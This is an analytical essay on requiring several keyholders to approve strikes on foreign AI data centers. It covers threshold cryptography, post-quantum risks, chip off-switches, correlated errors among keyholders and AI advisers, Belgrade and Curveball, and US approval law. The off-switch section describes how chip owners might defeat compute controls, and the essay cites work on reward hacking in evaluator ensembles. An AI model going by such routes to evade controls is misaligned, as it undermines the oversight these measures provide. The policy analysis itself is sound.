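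*Nuclear Command and Control* gives an example of what can happen when proof of authority isn't tied to the target. A commander sends orders as three-digit numbers, with even numbers meaning "attack Russia" and odd numbers meaning "attack China". An order is genuine if it leaves a secret remainder, here 12, when divided by 337. An enemy who guesses at an order has one chance in 337 of passing this test. But an enemy who intercepts the genuine order 12 can add 337 to get 349, which also passes and changes the target from Russia to China.

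A threshold signature usually looks the same whichever keyholders signed. This anonymity might suit an ally that fears retaliation, but not a legislature that later wants to know who approved a mistaken strike. A government that wants a record could have each keyholder also sign with a separate personal key.

The lock could instead require several personal signatures, without using threshold cryptography. This is simpler and easier to audit, but every lock must store the list of keyholders, and replacing one of them means updating every weapon. With a threshold signature, the lock stores a single public key, and the keyholders can change without any change to the lock.

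### Creating, refreshing and revoking shares

The dealer in Shamir's scheme knows the secret. Officials of one government may accept this, but allies or rivals would be unlikely to let one party create everyone's key. *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes* (Ingemarsson and Simmons, 1991) describes a way to do without a dealer. Each participant secretly chooses a random number, and the secret is the sum of these numbers, so everyone starts with a veto. Participants who trust some combination of the others to act for them can then split their own number into shares for those people.

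If everyone shares their number under the same threshold, they create an ordinary k-of-n scheme without anyone setting it up centrally. For example, the three keyholders could choose the lines 4 + 2x, 9 + 6x and 5 + 6x and send each other the matching points. Keyholder 1 gets 6 from its own line and receives 4 and 0 from the others, which add up to 10. The three lines add up to 18 + 14x, which is 7 + 3x modulo 11, the line from the first example. All three now hold the same shares as in that example, but none of them ever knew that the secret is 7.

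A participant might sabotage this by sending points that don't lie on one line. Verifiable secret sharing lets the recipients check for this. *Shamir Secret Sharing*, a set of notes, also describes *proactive* sharing, in which the holders periodically refresh their shares, so a thief must steal enough of them between one refresh and the next.

To refresh the shares in the example, the keyholders add the values of a line that passes through the origin, such as 4x, to their shares. The shares change from 10, 2 and 5 to 3, 10 and 6, but the secret is still 7. A spy who copied keyholder 1's old share and later stole keyholder 3's new one would calculate the secret as 1 instead of 7.

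Refreshing also helps to revoke a share. A minister who resigns can keep a copy of the old share, and as Shamir pointed out, a share is gone only when even its former holder can't get at it. If the others refresh without the minister, that copy no longer works with their new shares. It would still work with other old shares, so if enough former holders kept theirs, they could use the key together. The only complete remedy is to create a new key and make the lock reject the old one, which requires access to the lock.

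### Quantum computers and the findings of late 2026

One share in a 2-of-3 Shamir scheme fits every possible secret, so no computer can work out the secret from it. Signatures, by contrast, depend on a hardness assumption, which is a belief that some mathematical problem would take any attacker too long to solve. A public key contains enough information to work out the private key, and only the difficulty of the calculation protects it. A large quantum computer could do this calculation for Schnorr signatures and for ECDSA, another common type. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes how US government standards will move from such methods to ones meant to resist quantum computers.

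Threshold versions are at an earlier stage. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers to submit designs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. By autumn NIST had listed 60 preview papers from three rounds. The next step is full submissions, which include specifications, open-source code and test results. NIST planned to confirm the deadlines only after the last preview talks in October. The call is meant to collect reference material, so any official standard is probably years away.

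The main American standard for post-quantum signatures, ML-DSA, is harder to share than Schnorr. The signer has to discard attempts that would leak information about the key and try again, and a group must do this without showing one another the attempts. Three preview papers tackle the problem. The table sets the main families against what became public in 2026:

| Signature | Threshold designs on the NIST list | What 2026 changed |
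|---|---|---|
| Schnorr and ECDSA | Many, including FROST | Nothing in the lattice results; a large quantum computer would already break them |
| ML-DSA | Mithril, Quorus, TALUS | A new quantum attack in theory, far from practical |
| FALCON, the basis of the planned standard FN-DSA | ATMACA | The attack may affect its security analysis |
| HAWK, a candidate | Kettle | AI models broke a small challenge version |
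| Hash-based signatures | Haystack, TALH | Nothing in the lattice results, since they do not use lattices |

*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes a July result against the HAWK signature scheme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used two HAWK-256 challenge keys to work out keys good enough to forge signatures, in a few hours on one server. Another team used GPT-5.6 to attack the same scheme by a different route. No deployed system used HAWK.

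The findings of November 30 concern lattices, the grid-like mathematical objects behind ML-DSA, FALCON and HAWK. Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems on *structured* lattices, whose extra regularity makes them efficient to use. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists three standards whose security analysis could change: ML-DSA, FN-DSA and ML-KEM, which protects the exchange of encryption keys. The algorithm breaks none of them. Its advantage appears as the lattice's degree, a measure of its size, becomes extremely large, and the standards fix the degree at 256, 512 or 1024.

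A panel of cryptographers estimated in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2 to the power 1000 quantum operations against even the smallest version of ML-DSA. They expected the attack to improve, though, and mentioned separate new attacks on structured lattices that need only ordinary computers. Other results in Anthropic's release strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. On December 3, NIST (2026) published a statement on the implications of recent research on cryptographic security. Ryan, writing two days earlier, expected it to take weeks or months to work out what the quantum attack means for the standards.

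Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that three US cybersecurity bodies warned on December 2 of discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography in current use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The discoveries are unpublished, so outsiders can't check which threshold designs they would affect.

The danger is somewhat smaller for a strike authorization than for secret messages. An enemy can record an encrypted message today and read it in ten years, but a forged authorization is useless once its time window has closed. However, the lock's public key might stay inside a weapon for decades, and an attacker who broke it during that time could sign new orders.

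CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. A lock could require both an ML-DSA signature and a hash-based one, so that a forger would have to break both. Quick replacement is riskier here, because whoever can install a new scheme in the lock can also install a new set of keyholders. The keyholders would need a say in updates as well as strikes.

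If a government sends Shamir's shares over a network, an enemy who later breaks the encryption will have them, even though the sharing scheme itself is sound. Sending them by courier, as Simmons suggested for his missile battery, avoids that problem.

### What a valid authorization proves

A valid threshold signature proves that someone used enough shares to approve this exact text, and personal signatures can show whose keys took part. Neither can show that the owners of those keys acted freely, or acted at all. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes this problem in sealed earthquake sensors meant to monitor a nuclear test ban. If a government's own sensor detected a banned test, the government could claim that the official in charge of the key had defected and forged the data. The designers therefore had each sensor generate its own key after both sides had sealed the device, so that no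 official ever held the key. That solution doesn't work for consent, because the human keyholder has to control the key.

A signature also cannot prove that the target is what the keyholders believe it is. They may have signed the correct coordinates of a building that only runs chatbots. The intelligence service could sign its report too, which would prove who wrote it and that nobody had altered it since, but not that it was correct. And cryptography cannot stop a state from firing a weapon that has no lock.

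### Off-switches in the target's own chips

That last problem would be smaller if the lock were built into the AI hardware itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists "multilateral maiming (joint off-switches)" among the ways to make MAIM more stable, alongside espionage, verification and one-sided sabotage. A *joint off-switch* is a mechanism in AI hardware that lets several parties shut the hardware down by shared authorization. The owner agrees to the switch in advance, perhaps in return for rivals' promises not to attack and to accept the same switch in their own chips.

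A chip with an off-switch could run normally until it receives a signed order to stop, or it could need a signed license that expires, say, every month. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposed a licensing design with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip. Each block checks the license's signature, and a fresh random number in every request prevents the owner from reusing an old license. The number of blocks is meant to make it impractical to disable them all by physical tampering.

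The choice between a stop order and a license reverses the effect of a k-of-n rule. Suppose the owner and its rival each hold one of two keys. If a stop order needs both, the owner can block it, and the switch is useless against an owner that is cheating. If a license needs both, the rival can shut the owner down simply by not signing. Adding a third keyholder that both sides can tolerate gives more workable options:

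| Rule | Who can shut the chips down |
|---|---|
| Stop order, 2-of-2 | Only owner and rival together |
| License, 2-of-2 | Either one, by refusing |
| Stop order, 2-of-3 | Any two of owner, rival and third party |
| License, 2-of-3 | Any two of them, by refusing |

Under both 2-of-3 rules, the third party decides whenever the owner and the rival disagree. The two rules differ when messages fail to arrive. If the network is down or the third party has collapsed, chips that wait for a stop order keep running. Licensed chips also keep running as long as the owner and the rival both sign, but if the rival refuses, they stop when the license expires.

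A shutdown has a large advantage over a strike because it is reversible. If the keyholders were wrong about a training run, they could issue a new license, and the owner would have lost time instead of a building and the people in it. The keyholders would still need evidence that the run was dangerous, and the interruption could hurt customers if the same chips handled payments or hospital records.

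Trust in the hardware is a problem for both sides. The owner holds the chips and may try to remove the switch. Designers of nuclear weapons plan for the same threat from thieves. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that after tests found that one-millimeter fragments of a chip could survive a control device's self-destruction, programmers split the key into two parts and stored them more than a millimeter apart. The designers also assume that a government that steals a shipment of bombs would sacrifice some to get one working. A government with 100,000 AI chips could ruin thousands in its laboratories while looking for a way around the switch, and unlike a thief, it would have no armed guards to get past.

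The owner, conversely, worries that the chips do more than the agreement allows. For the test-ban sensors, cryptographers proposed that one side build several devices and the other take some apart. This works well if only a few devices have been tampered with. If 1 percent of the chips in a shipment had an extra circuit, dismantling 300 at random would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Dismantling helps less if every chip has the extra circuit, because inspectors would have to recognize it among billions of transistors.

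The switch's messages could also leak secrets. Under President Carter, the United States considered moving 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, with Soviet sensors that would report only whether a silo was full. Some signature schemes use a random number for each signature, and a signer can choose that number to hide extra information. Ten bits hidden in a sensor's signature would have been enough to identify the silo. A chip that regularly sent signed license requests to a rival could leak facts about the cluster in the same way, unless its signature scheme gave the signer no such choice.

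The hardest objection to meet is probably that a jointly held off-switch could be used for coercion. A rival with a key could threaten to turn off much of an economy's computing during a dispute that had nothing to do with AI, and a thief who stole enough shares could do the same. Even a suspected switch can cause trouble, as when China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. A threshold that a rival cannot reach alone reduces the danger, but only if the other keyholders would resist pressure from that rival in a crisis.

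Chips already in use have no such lock. Hendrycks and colleagues consider adding location checks to AI chips through a firmware update a manageable technical task, but an owner who doesn't want a switch can decline the update. They also say that technical fixes alone can't verify that obsolete chips have been taken out of service. Old chips remain useful for a long time. The A100s in Yandex's supercomputers, a 2020 design, were still running when Ukraine hit them. An owner could also copy half-trained weights from a licensed cluster to unlicensed chips and continue training more slowly. Neither side could therefore rely on an off-switch agreement without a trustworthy count of old chips.

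## How added keys change the odds of mistaken and missed strikes

A lock or signature scheme can ensure that a strike has the required consents, but the keyholders may still consent to a mistaken strike. How much extra keyholders reduce that risk depends on how many must consent, how rare real targets are and, above all, where the keyholders get their information.

### Independent keyholders

Suppose intelligence officers bring suspect sites to the keyholders one at a time. A site is real if a dangerous training run is under way there, and false otherwise. Each keyholder decides independently, approving a strike on a real site with probability 0.9 and on a false one with probability 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how well officials can recognize such a run.

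If *q* is the probability that one keyholder approves, the probability that at least *k* of *n* approve is

P = Σ C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* keyholders out of *n*. Setting *q* to 0.1 gives the chance of approving a strike on a false site. Setting it to 0.9 gives the chance of approving a strike on a real one, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of a missed strike. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the chance of a mistaken approval is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, and the chance of a miss is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 27.1 percent. Under a 2-of-3 rule, both are 2.8 percent.

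These rates don't yet show how often a strike would hit the right place, because that also depends on how many suspect sites are real. Suppose 5 percent are, so that 1,000 suspect sites include 50 real ones and 950 false ones:

| Rule | Mistaken approvals | Misses | Share of strikes that hit a real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 10% (95 sites) | 10% (5 sites) | 32% |
| 1-of-3 | 27.1% (257 sites) | 0.1% (almost none) | 16% |
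| 2-of-3 | 2.8% (27 sites) | 2.8% (1 or 2 sites) | 65% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% (1 site) | 27.1% (14 sites) | 97% |

A single keyholder who judges nine sites in ten correctly would still hit twice as many false sites as real ones. The 2-of-3 rule would lead to fewer mistaken strikes and fewer missed ones, and 65 percent of its strikes would hit real sites. That figure averages two very different cases. About half of the strikes would have all three approvals, and 97 percent of those would be right. The other half would have two approvals and one refusal, and only 32 percent of those would be right, the same as with one key, because the refusal cancels out one of the approvals.

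The same pattern holds for larger groups. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. Their majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent when the vote is 8 to 6. A government with a 2-of-3 rule might therefore treat a split vote as a reason to look for more evidence before attacking.

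Per 1,000 sites, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 avoids about 26 mistaken strikes and adds about 12 missed ones. 3-of-3 is therefore better unless a missed strike does more than 2.1 times as much harm as a mistaken one. One key is better than 3-of-3 only if a missed strike is at least 11 times as harmful as a mistaken one.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) by comparing hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any of several people can approve it. Hierarchies turn down more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones, so a hierarchy does better when most proposals are bad. At a 5 percent base rate most proposed strikes are bad, which favors a high threshold. But Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that under MAIM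 a state may believe that missing a real threat would endanger its existence. The ratio is an input to the calculation, so someone who agrees could set it far above 11, while someone who thinks that bombing a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war might set it below 1.

It also leaves out refusals for political reasons, which would add missed strikes, and repeated requests, which would add mistaken ones. If officials could submit the same false site ten times and the keyholders judged it afresh each time, the chance of at least one approval would be 65 percent with one key, 25 percent under 2-of-3 and 1 percent under 3-of-3. Real keyholders would remember their last answer, so these figures are too high. Still, expiring approvals protect against outdated targeting but give officials more chances to ask.

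### When the keyholders share a source

The figures so far assume that the keyholders make their mistakes independently. A *common-cause error* misleads several of them at once because they rely on the same source. Suppose that half the time all three follow one shared assessment, which is as reliable as a single keyholder, and the other half they judge independently. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the chance of a mistaken approval is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 5 percent, which is fifty times the earlier figure. Misses fall to about 19 percent, because the keyholders also approve real targets together. Of 1,000 suspect sites, they would approve strikes on 41 real targets and 48 false ones, so only 46 percent of the approved strikes would be on real targets.

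Moving to a 5-of-5 rule with the same half-shared evidence hardly changes the number of mistaken strikes, but it lowers the number of real targets hit from 41 to 37. The share of strikes that are right falls to 44 percent. In this example, two fully independent keyholders would do much better than three who share a source. Under a 2-of-2 rule, 81 percent of their strikes would be right, and they would miss 19 percent of real targets, about as many as the three would.

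Even if the three followed the shared assessment only a tenth of the time, the share of right strikes under 3-of-3 would fall from 97 to 78 percent. The quality of the source also matters. If they followed it half the time but it was wrong about only 1 percent of sites, 89 percent of strikes would be right. A government with one excellent source may therefore lose little by letting everyone use it, provided it knows how good the source is.

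*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of the limit, showing that adding members to a committee does not help in situations that mislead the whole committee. It also uses a standard formula for the number of independent voters equivalent to a committee of *n* members, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *r* is the correlation between members' errors. The correlation in the half-shared example is 0.5, so the three keyholders are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and adding more keyholders could never raise that number above 2.

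The keyholders couldn't detect a shared error by counting votes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error shared by all members of an ensemble produces no disagreement. Three approvals based on the same evidence would look the same as three based on separate evidence.

### Juries, guards and strategic votes

The hope that more judges make better decisions goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem for an odd number of independent, equally reliable voters choosing between two answers. If each voter is right more often than not, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows. The theorem supports majority rules such as 2-of-3 or 3-of-5, but not rules that give every voter a veto.

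Independent errors are rare in practice. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three automatic classifiers that identified members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. Each was about 85 to 87 percent accurate. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time, but it was right only 87.7 percent of the time. Requiring two particular classifiers to agree before counting someone as a member of the public gave the fewest false identifications but missed more real ones.

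In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether more guards make nuclear facilities safer. Besides common-cause errors, he warned of shirking, where each guard relies on the others to notice trouble, and overcompensation, where an organization that feels safer takes more risks.

Keyholders who judge independently would have to become very careless to cancel the benefit of extra keys. Each of three would need to approve about 46 percent of false sites before a 3-of-3 rule let through as many as one careful keyholder. Shirking does more damage when keyholders copy a colleague's answer, because that turns three judgments into one. Intelligence officers could also start forwarding weaker cases because they trust the keyholders to weed them out. If only 1 percent of the suspect sites they forwarded were real, the share of strikes under a 2-of-3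 rule that hit real sites would fall from 65 to 26 percent, even with the keyholders as careful as before.

In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued against requiring unanimous verdicts. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote changes the outcome only if everyone else votes guilty. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt may reason that, in that case, the other eleven have seen evidence of guilt, and so vote guilty too. They showed that if jurors reason this way, the risk of convicting an innocent person does not disappear as a unanimous jury grows, though it does under majority rule.

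Whether this matters depends on the number of keyholders. Suppose they judge independently and are willing to strike if the site is more likely real than not. With three keyholders, if one doubts the site and the other two approve, it is only 32 percent likely to be real, so the doubter should refuse. With five, four approvals against one doubt make the site 97 percent likely to be real, so signing looks sensible. But if doubters always signed, approvals would carry no information. The stable result is that doubters sign about 17 percent of the time. A 5-of-5 rule then approves about 0.1 percent of false sites, which is no better than a 3-of-3 rule, and misses 35 percent of real ones, compared with 27 percent under 3-of-3.

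Two papers from 2000 offer good replies. Peter Coughlan argued in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* that jurors talk before they vote, and that they have reason to share their evidence honestly if they want much the same outcome. He also pointed out that a real jury that cannot agree produces a mistrial, not an acquittal. For *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in the laboratory. Many subjects did vote to convict against their own evidence under unanimity, but the groups still made fewer wrongful convictions than under majority rule.

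David Austen-Smith and Feddersen answered in 2006 that discussion is less reliable when people are unsure of one another's preferences, because a unanimity rule gives them more reason to withhold evidence. Keyholders from different agencies or governments could easily be in that position. A keyholder who hears a confident colleague first may also stop judging independently, a risk that matters more here than in a jury room. As a compromise, each keyholder could write down a verdict and the evidence for it before the discussion starts. A doubter who suspects that the other four have all read the same report has much less reason to defer to them.

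### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring about 20 staff. The planners had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency some 300 meters away. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Under Secretary of State Pickering, 1999) and *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (CIA director Tenet, 1999) give the official American explanation.

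The CIA knew the street address of the agency it was targeting but not the coordinates. An intelligence officer estimated the position by comparing house numbers on parallel streets, a method soldiers use to find their way but too rough for bombing. The CIA then reviewed the target at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had located the building. Military staffs in Europe and at the Pentagon assessed the target's military value and the risk to its neighbors but took the location for granted.

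The remaining safeguards relied on databases. Reviewers at the US European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in a database, a check that Tenet called circular. Planners also consulted a list of buildings they must not hit. As Pickering told the Chinese government, the target and no-hit databases "were not independently constructed", and they repeated the address that the embassy had left in 1996. The target had formally passed at least half a dozen checks, but nobody had tested one officer's estimate of where it was.

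The embassy's new address was in the phone book, American diplomats had visited the building, and some intelligence employees knew where it was, but nobody consulted these sources. One officer came across the target by chance and objected because he remembered that the procurement agency was a block away. He called the military task force in Naples on May 4 and found supporting information that evening, but left for training. When he returned on May 7, he learned that the building was on that night's target list. By the time he reached Naples again, the bomber was on its way. Recollections differ about what he said, and his doubts never reached a senior commander.

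He didn't know the building was an embassy, but he didn't need to know that to stop the strike. He had the only independent piece of evidence in the process but was not a keyholder.

These accounts come from the government that dropped the bombs, and China did not accept them, but they are not very flattering to that government. Tenet had warned in a secret document two months earlier that the military's intelligence databases needed better upkeep, according to *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000).

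### One defector and several intelligence services

The reviewers in the Belgrade case failed to question a location, but before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, intelligence services did ask whether the country had biological weapons, and many of them reached the same wrong answer. In an October 2002 estimate, the American agencies went from judging that Iraq could have such weapons to judging with high confidence that it did.

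The change depended largely on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described factories on trucks. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) traces his story from the German foreign intelligence service to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and then to the CIA. Secretary of State Colin Powell had his staff spend days at CIA headquarters checking each claim for his February 2003 speech to the United Nations, but the speech still included Curveball's factories. Only one American official had met Curveball before the invasion, and that official had come away with doubts.

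Powell told the United Nations that other sources had corroborated the story. A presidential commission later found that Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the mobile factories, while three other sources had supplied one each. The DIA had already declared one of the three a fabricator, but nobody had withdrawn his report, and another recanted after the invasion. American inspectors searched Iraq and found no sign that the factories had existed.

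Analysts explained away some of the independent contrary evidence. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball's trucks supposedly took, and analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure meant to fool them. They had underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before the 1991 Gulf War and were determined not to do so again. Curveball's influence even reached subjects he had claimed no inside knowledge of, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. Separate sources are therefore of limited use if everyone reads them with the same theory in mind.

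Bringing in more countries didn't help much. Another foreign service that received Curveball's reports told the CIA in April 2002 that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, but continued to back the reports officially. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Arms Control Association, 2004) reported that Britain's official review, led by Lord Butler, criticized "over-reliance" on questionable human sources. The Acronym Institute's summary of the review adds that Britain had to withdraw several claims as unreliable, including one that Iraq had recently produced biological agents. If officials in three capitals had held keys to a strike on the supposed factories, each could have cited the confidence of the other two.

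Both cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often shared sources mislead people. Tenet told Congress that the Kosovo campaign had struck many hundreds of targets with very few errors. Pickering said that record was part of the problem, because a long run of correct locations had given everyone confidence in the procedure.

### What would count as independent evidence of a training run

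A satellite photograph, a record of chip purchases and an estimate of power use may come from three agencies, but all three mostly measure a site's size. If the owner is only serving customers, they will all mislead in the same direction. Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. The keyholders would probably be reviewing a suspect site because it was large, so further evidence of its size would add almost nothing.

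More useful evidence would bear on different parts of the claim and could fail for different reasons:

| Evidence | What it could help to show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Images and chip purchases | The site has enough computing for a large run | The owner may use the chips for customers |
| Power use over time | Whether the load looks more like training or customer demand | Mixed use, or a deliberately disguised load |
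| Files or messages from the developer's network | What the developer is training, and how | Planted or outdated material |
| A person inside the project | What the managers intend | Lies, exaggeration or limited access |
| Published research and hiring | Which methods the developer may be using | Secrecy about the most important work |

Arnold wants states to watch algorithms, model designs and more efficient uses of data as closely as they watch chips. He points to DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American policymakers in January 2025 because the Chinese company built it with much less computing than its American competitors. Such advances are harder to see from outside than chips are, so the evidence that would best complement a satellite image is also the hardest to get.

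A rival trying to hide a training run could also falsify several kinds of evidence in this table at once, by planting false files, telling its employees to mislead and keeping the power load steady. Keyholders would need to trace each report to its original source and count two reports from different services as one if both come from the same informant.

Even with perfect evidence of a training run, the keyholders could all share a mistaken theory of what the finished model would be able to do. The analysts who explained away the wall in Iraq made this kind of mistake, and a fourth or fifth informant would probably not have corrected it.

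### When the keyholders consult AI

Keyholders with little time and a lot of technical evidence to read would probably ask AI systems for help. If they all used the same system and followed its advice, a 3-of-3 rule would work like a single key. Research in 2025 and 2026 suggests that using models from different companies helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

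Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) asked nine models from seven families to classify how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models counted for about as much as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.

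Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models and got results close to the half-shared example. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93 percent accurate at picking the better of two chatbot answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the correlation in the worked example were 0.56, only about 43 percent of strikes under a 3-of-3 rule would be right. Nobody has tested whether models' errors about data centers would be as similar as their errors about chatbot answers.

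Forecasting is closer to what keyholders would want from an AI. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because two perfect forecasters who give a coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads will make the same error however it lands. Spiro also found no sign that such models had pulled human forecasters toward the models' mistakes, although the test was too small to rule this out. The human forecasters were experienced and did better than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Officials facing a technical file they barely understood might defer much more.

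Mixing strong and weak models is one way to get more varied errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved on their own. The gain in independence may not justify adding much weaker judges.

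Rivals could exploit any overlap in the AI models that keyholders' staffs use. A state that wanted to hide a run, or to make a harmless site look alarming, could test its deceptions on the commercial models that foreign officials were likely to use. It would be safer for at least one keyholder's staff to work from the raw evidence without AI help and record a verdict before seeing anyone else's.

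Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to identify the mistakes that judges share. A government could do this with data centers in its own country, where it can establish what the chips were doing. It could give each keyholder's team the kind of evidence that a foreign spy service might collect about those sites, and see how often the teams were wrong about the same site.

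## Officials of the striking state as keyholders

A government can most easily appoint its own officials as keyholders. They already have security clearances, they can meet within the hour, and no foreign government has to learn of the plan. In the United States, whose rules are mostly public, hardly any officials now hold a key. The president can order an attack on a foreign data center without anyone else's approval, and most of the laws that involve other people only require the government to notify them, often afterward.

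### Who must consent and who must be told

An order for an open U.S. military strike normally passes from the president through the defense secretary to a military commander. The president can change this route, so the secretary does not hold a key. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, but this consultation does not require Congress's agreement. The president must also report to both chambers in writing within 48 hours of sending the forces.

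The resolution also requires the president to end unauthorized hostilities within 60 days, but a strike on a data center might take one night. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* cites a review of nearly 40 reports in which presidents described hostilities as a response to a threat, a rescue or the protection of Americans. Thirty of those operations ended within a day or two, before the president had filed the report.

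Military cyberattacks involve even less consultation. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* treats clandestine operations authorized by the president or the defense secretary as traditional military activities, which exempts them from the stricter rules for covert action. An operation can count as "sensitive" if, for example, it targets a country that the United States is not fighting and carries a medium or high risk of political retaliation. An attack on a Chinese training cluster would almost certainly qualify. The secretary must notify the defense committees of Congress in writing of any sensitive operation, but can do so up to 48 hours after it takes place.

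NSPM-13, a classified presidential directive, governs approval within the executive branch. The 2018 directive let the Pentagon start cyber operations without first getting White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. The president's key therefore became optional for these operations. The Biden administration reviewed the directive, and the second Trump administration planned to re-examine it, according to a Nextgov/FCW report that Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reposted. No new version appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell exactly who approves an operation now.

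The closest thing to a two-key rule in public American cyber policy is a memorandum that President Trump signed on August 12, 2026. It covers operations against foreign criminal organizations, not states, and lets vetted private companies carry them out under government supervision. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security choose executive directors, who must review and approve every operation. Companies must also report it if they come to believe that an operation could kill someone or amount to an armed attack. A cyber operation against a criminal group may therefore need more approvals than one against a foreign state's AI training cluster.

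Deniable sabotage by an intelligence agency is covert action, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that the same rules apply if the agency uses cyber tools. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must determine in a written *finding* that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written version can follow within 48 hours. No agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding, and only the president can make one, so the president is the sole keyholder.

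The president must normally report the finding to the two intelligence committees before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president can tell only eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each committee. The president can also delay the notice, provided an explanation follows "in a timely fashion". The people notified cannot block the action.

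| Route | Whose consent the public rules require | Whom the government must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Open military strike | The president | Congress, by consultation before if possible and in writing within 48 hours after |
| Clandestine military cyberattack | The president or the defense secretary | The defense committees, within 48 hours after a sensitive operation |
| Covert action | The president, in a finding | The intelligence committees or eight leaders, normally before |

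An administration can choose among these routes. If the military's Cyber Command and the CIA could both disable a cluster's cooling system, an administration that chose Cyber Command would give notice after the attack instead of before it. If a multi-key rule covered only one route, administrations would use the others, so the rule would have to apply to any attack on the target, whichever agency carried it out.

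Advance notice still has some value. A senator who hears of a plan can argue against it in private or threaten the agency's budget, though the president can go ahead anyway.

### Congress and the Iran war of 2026

The war with Iran tested what legislators can do when they object. American bombing began on February 28, and the president's report to Congress on March 2 made May 1 the deadline for ending hostilities or getting authorization. That day, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had already "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire in April. The US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) shows that earlier presidents of both parties had also split conflicts into separate episodes to avoid the deadline, though they usually had a better case that the episodes were unconnected.

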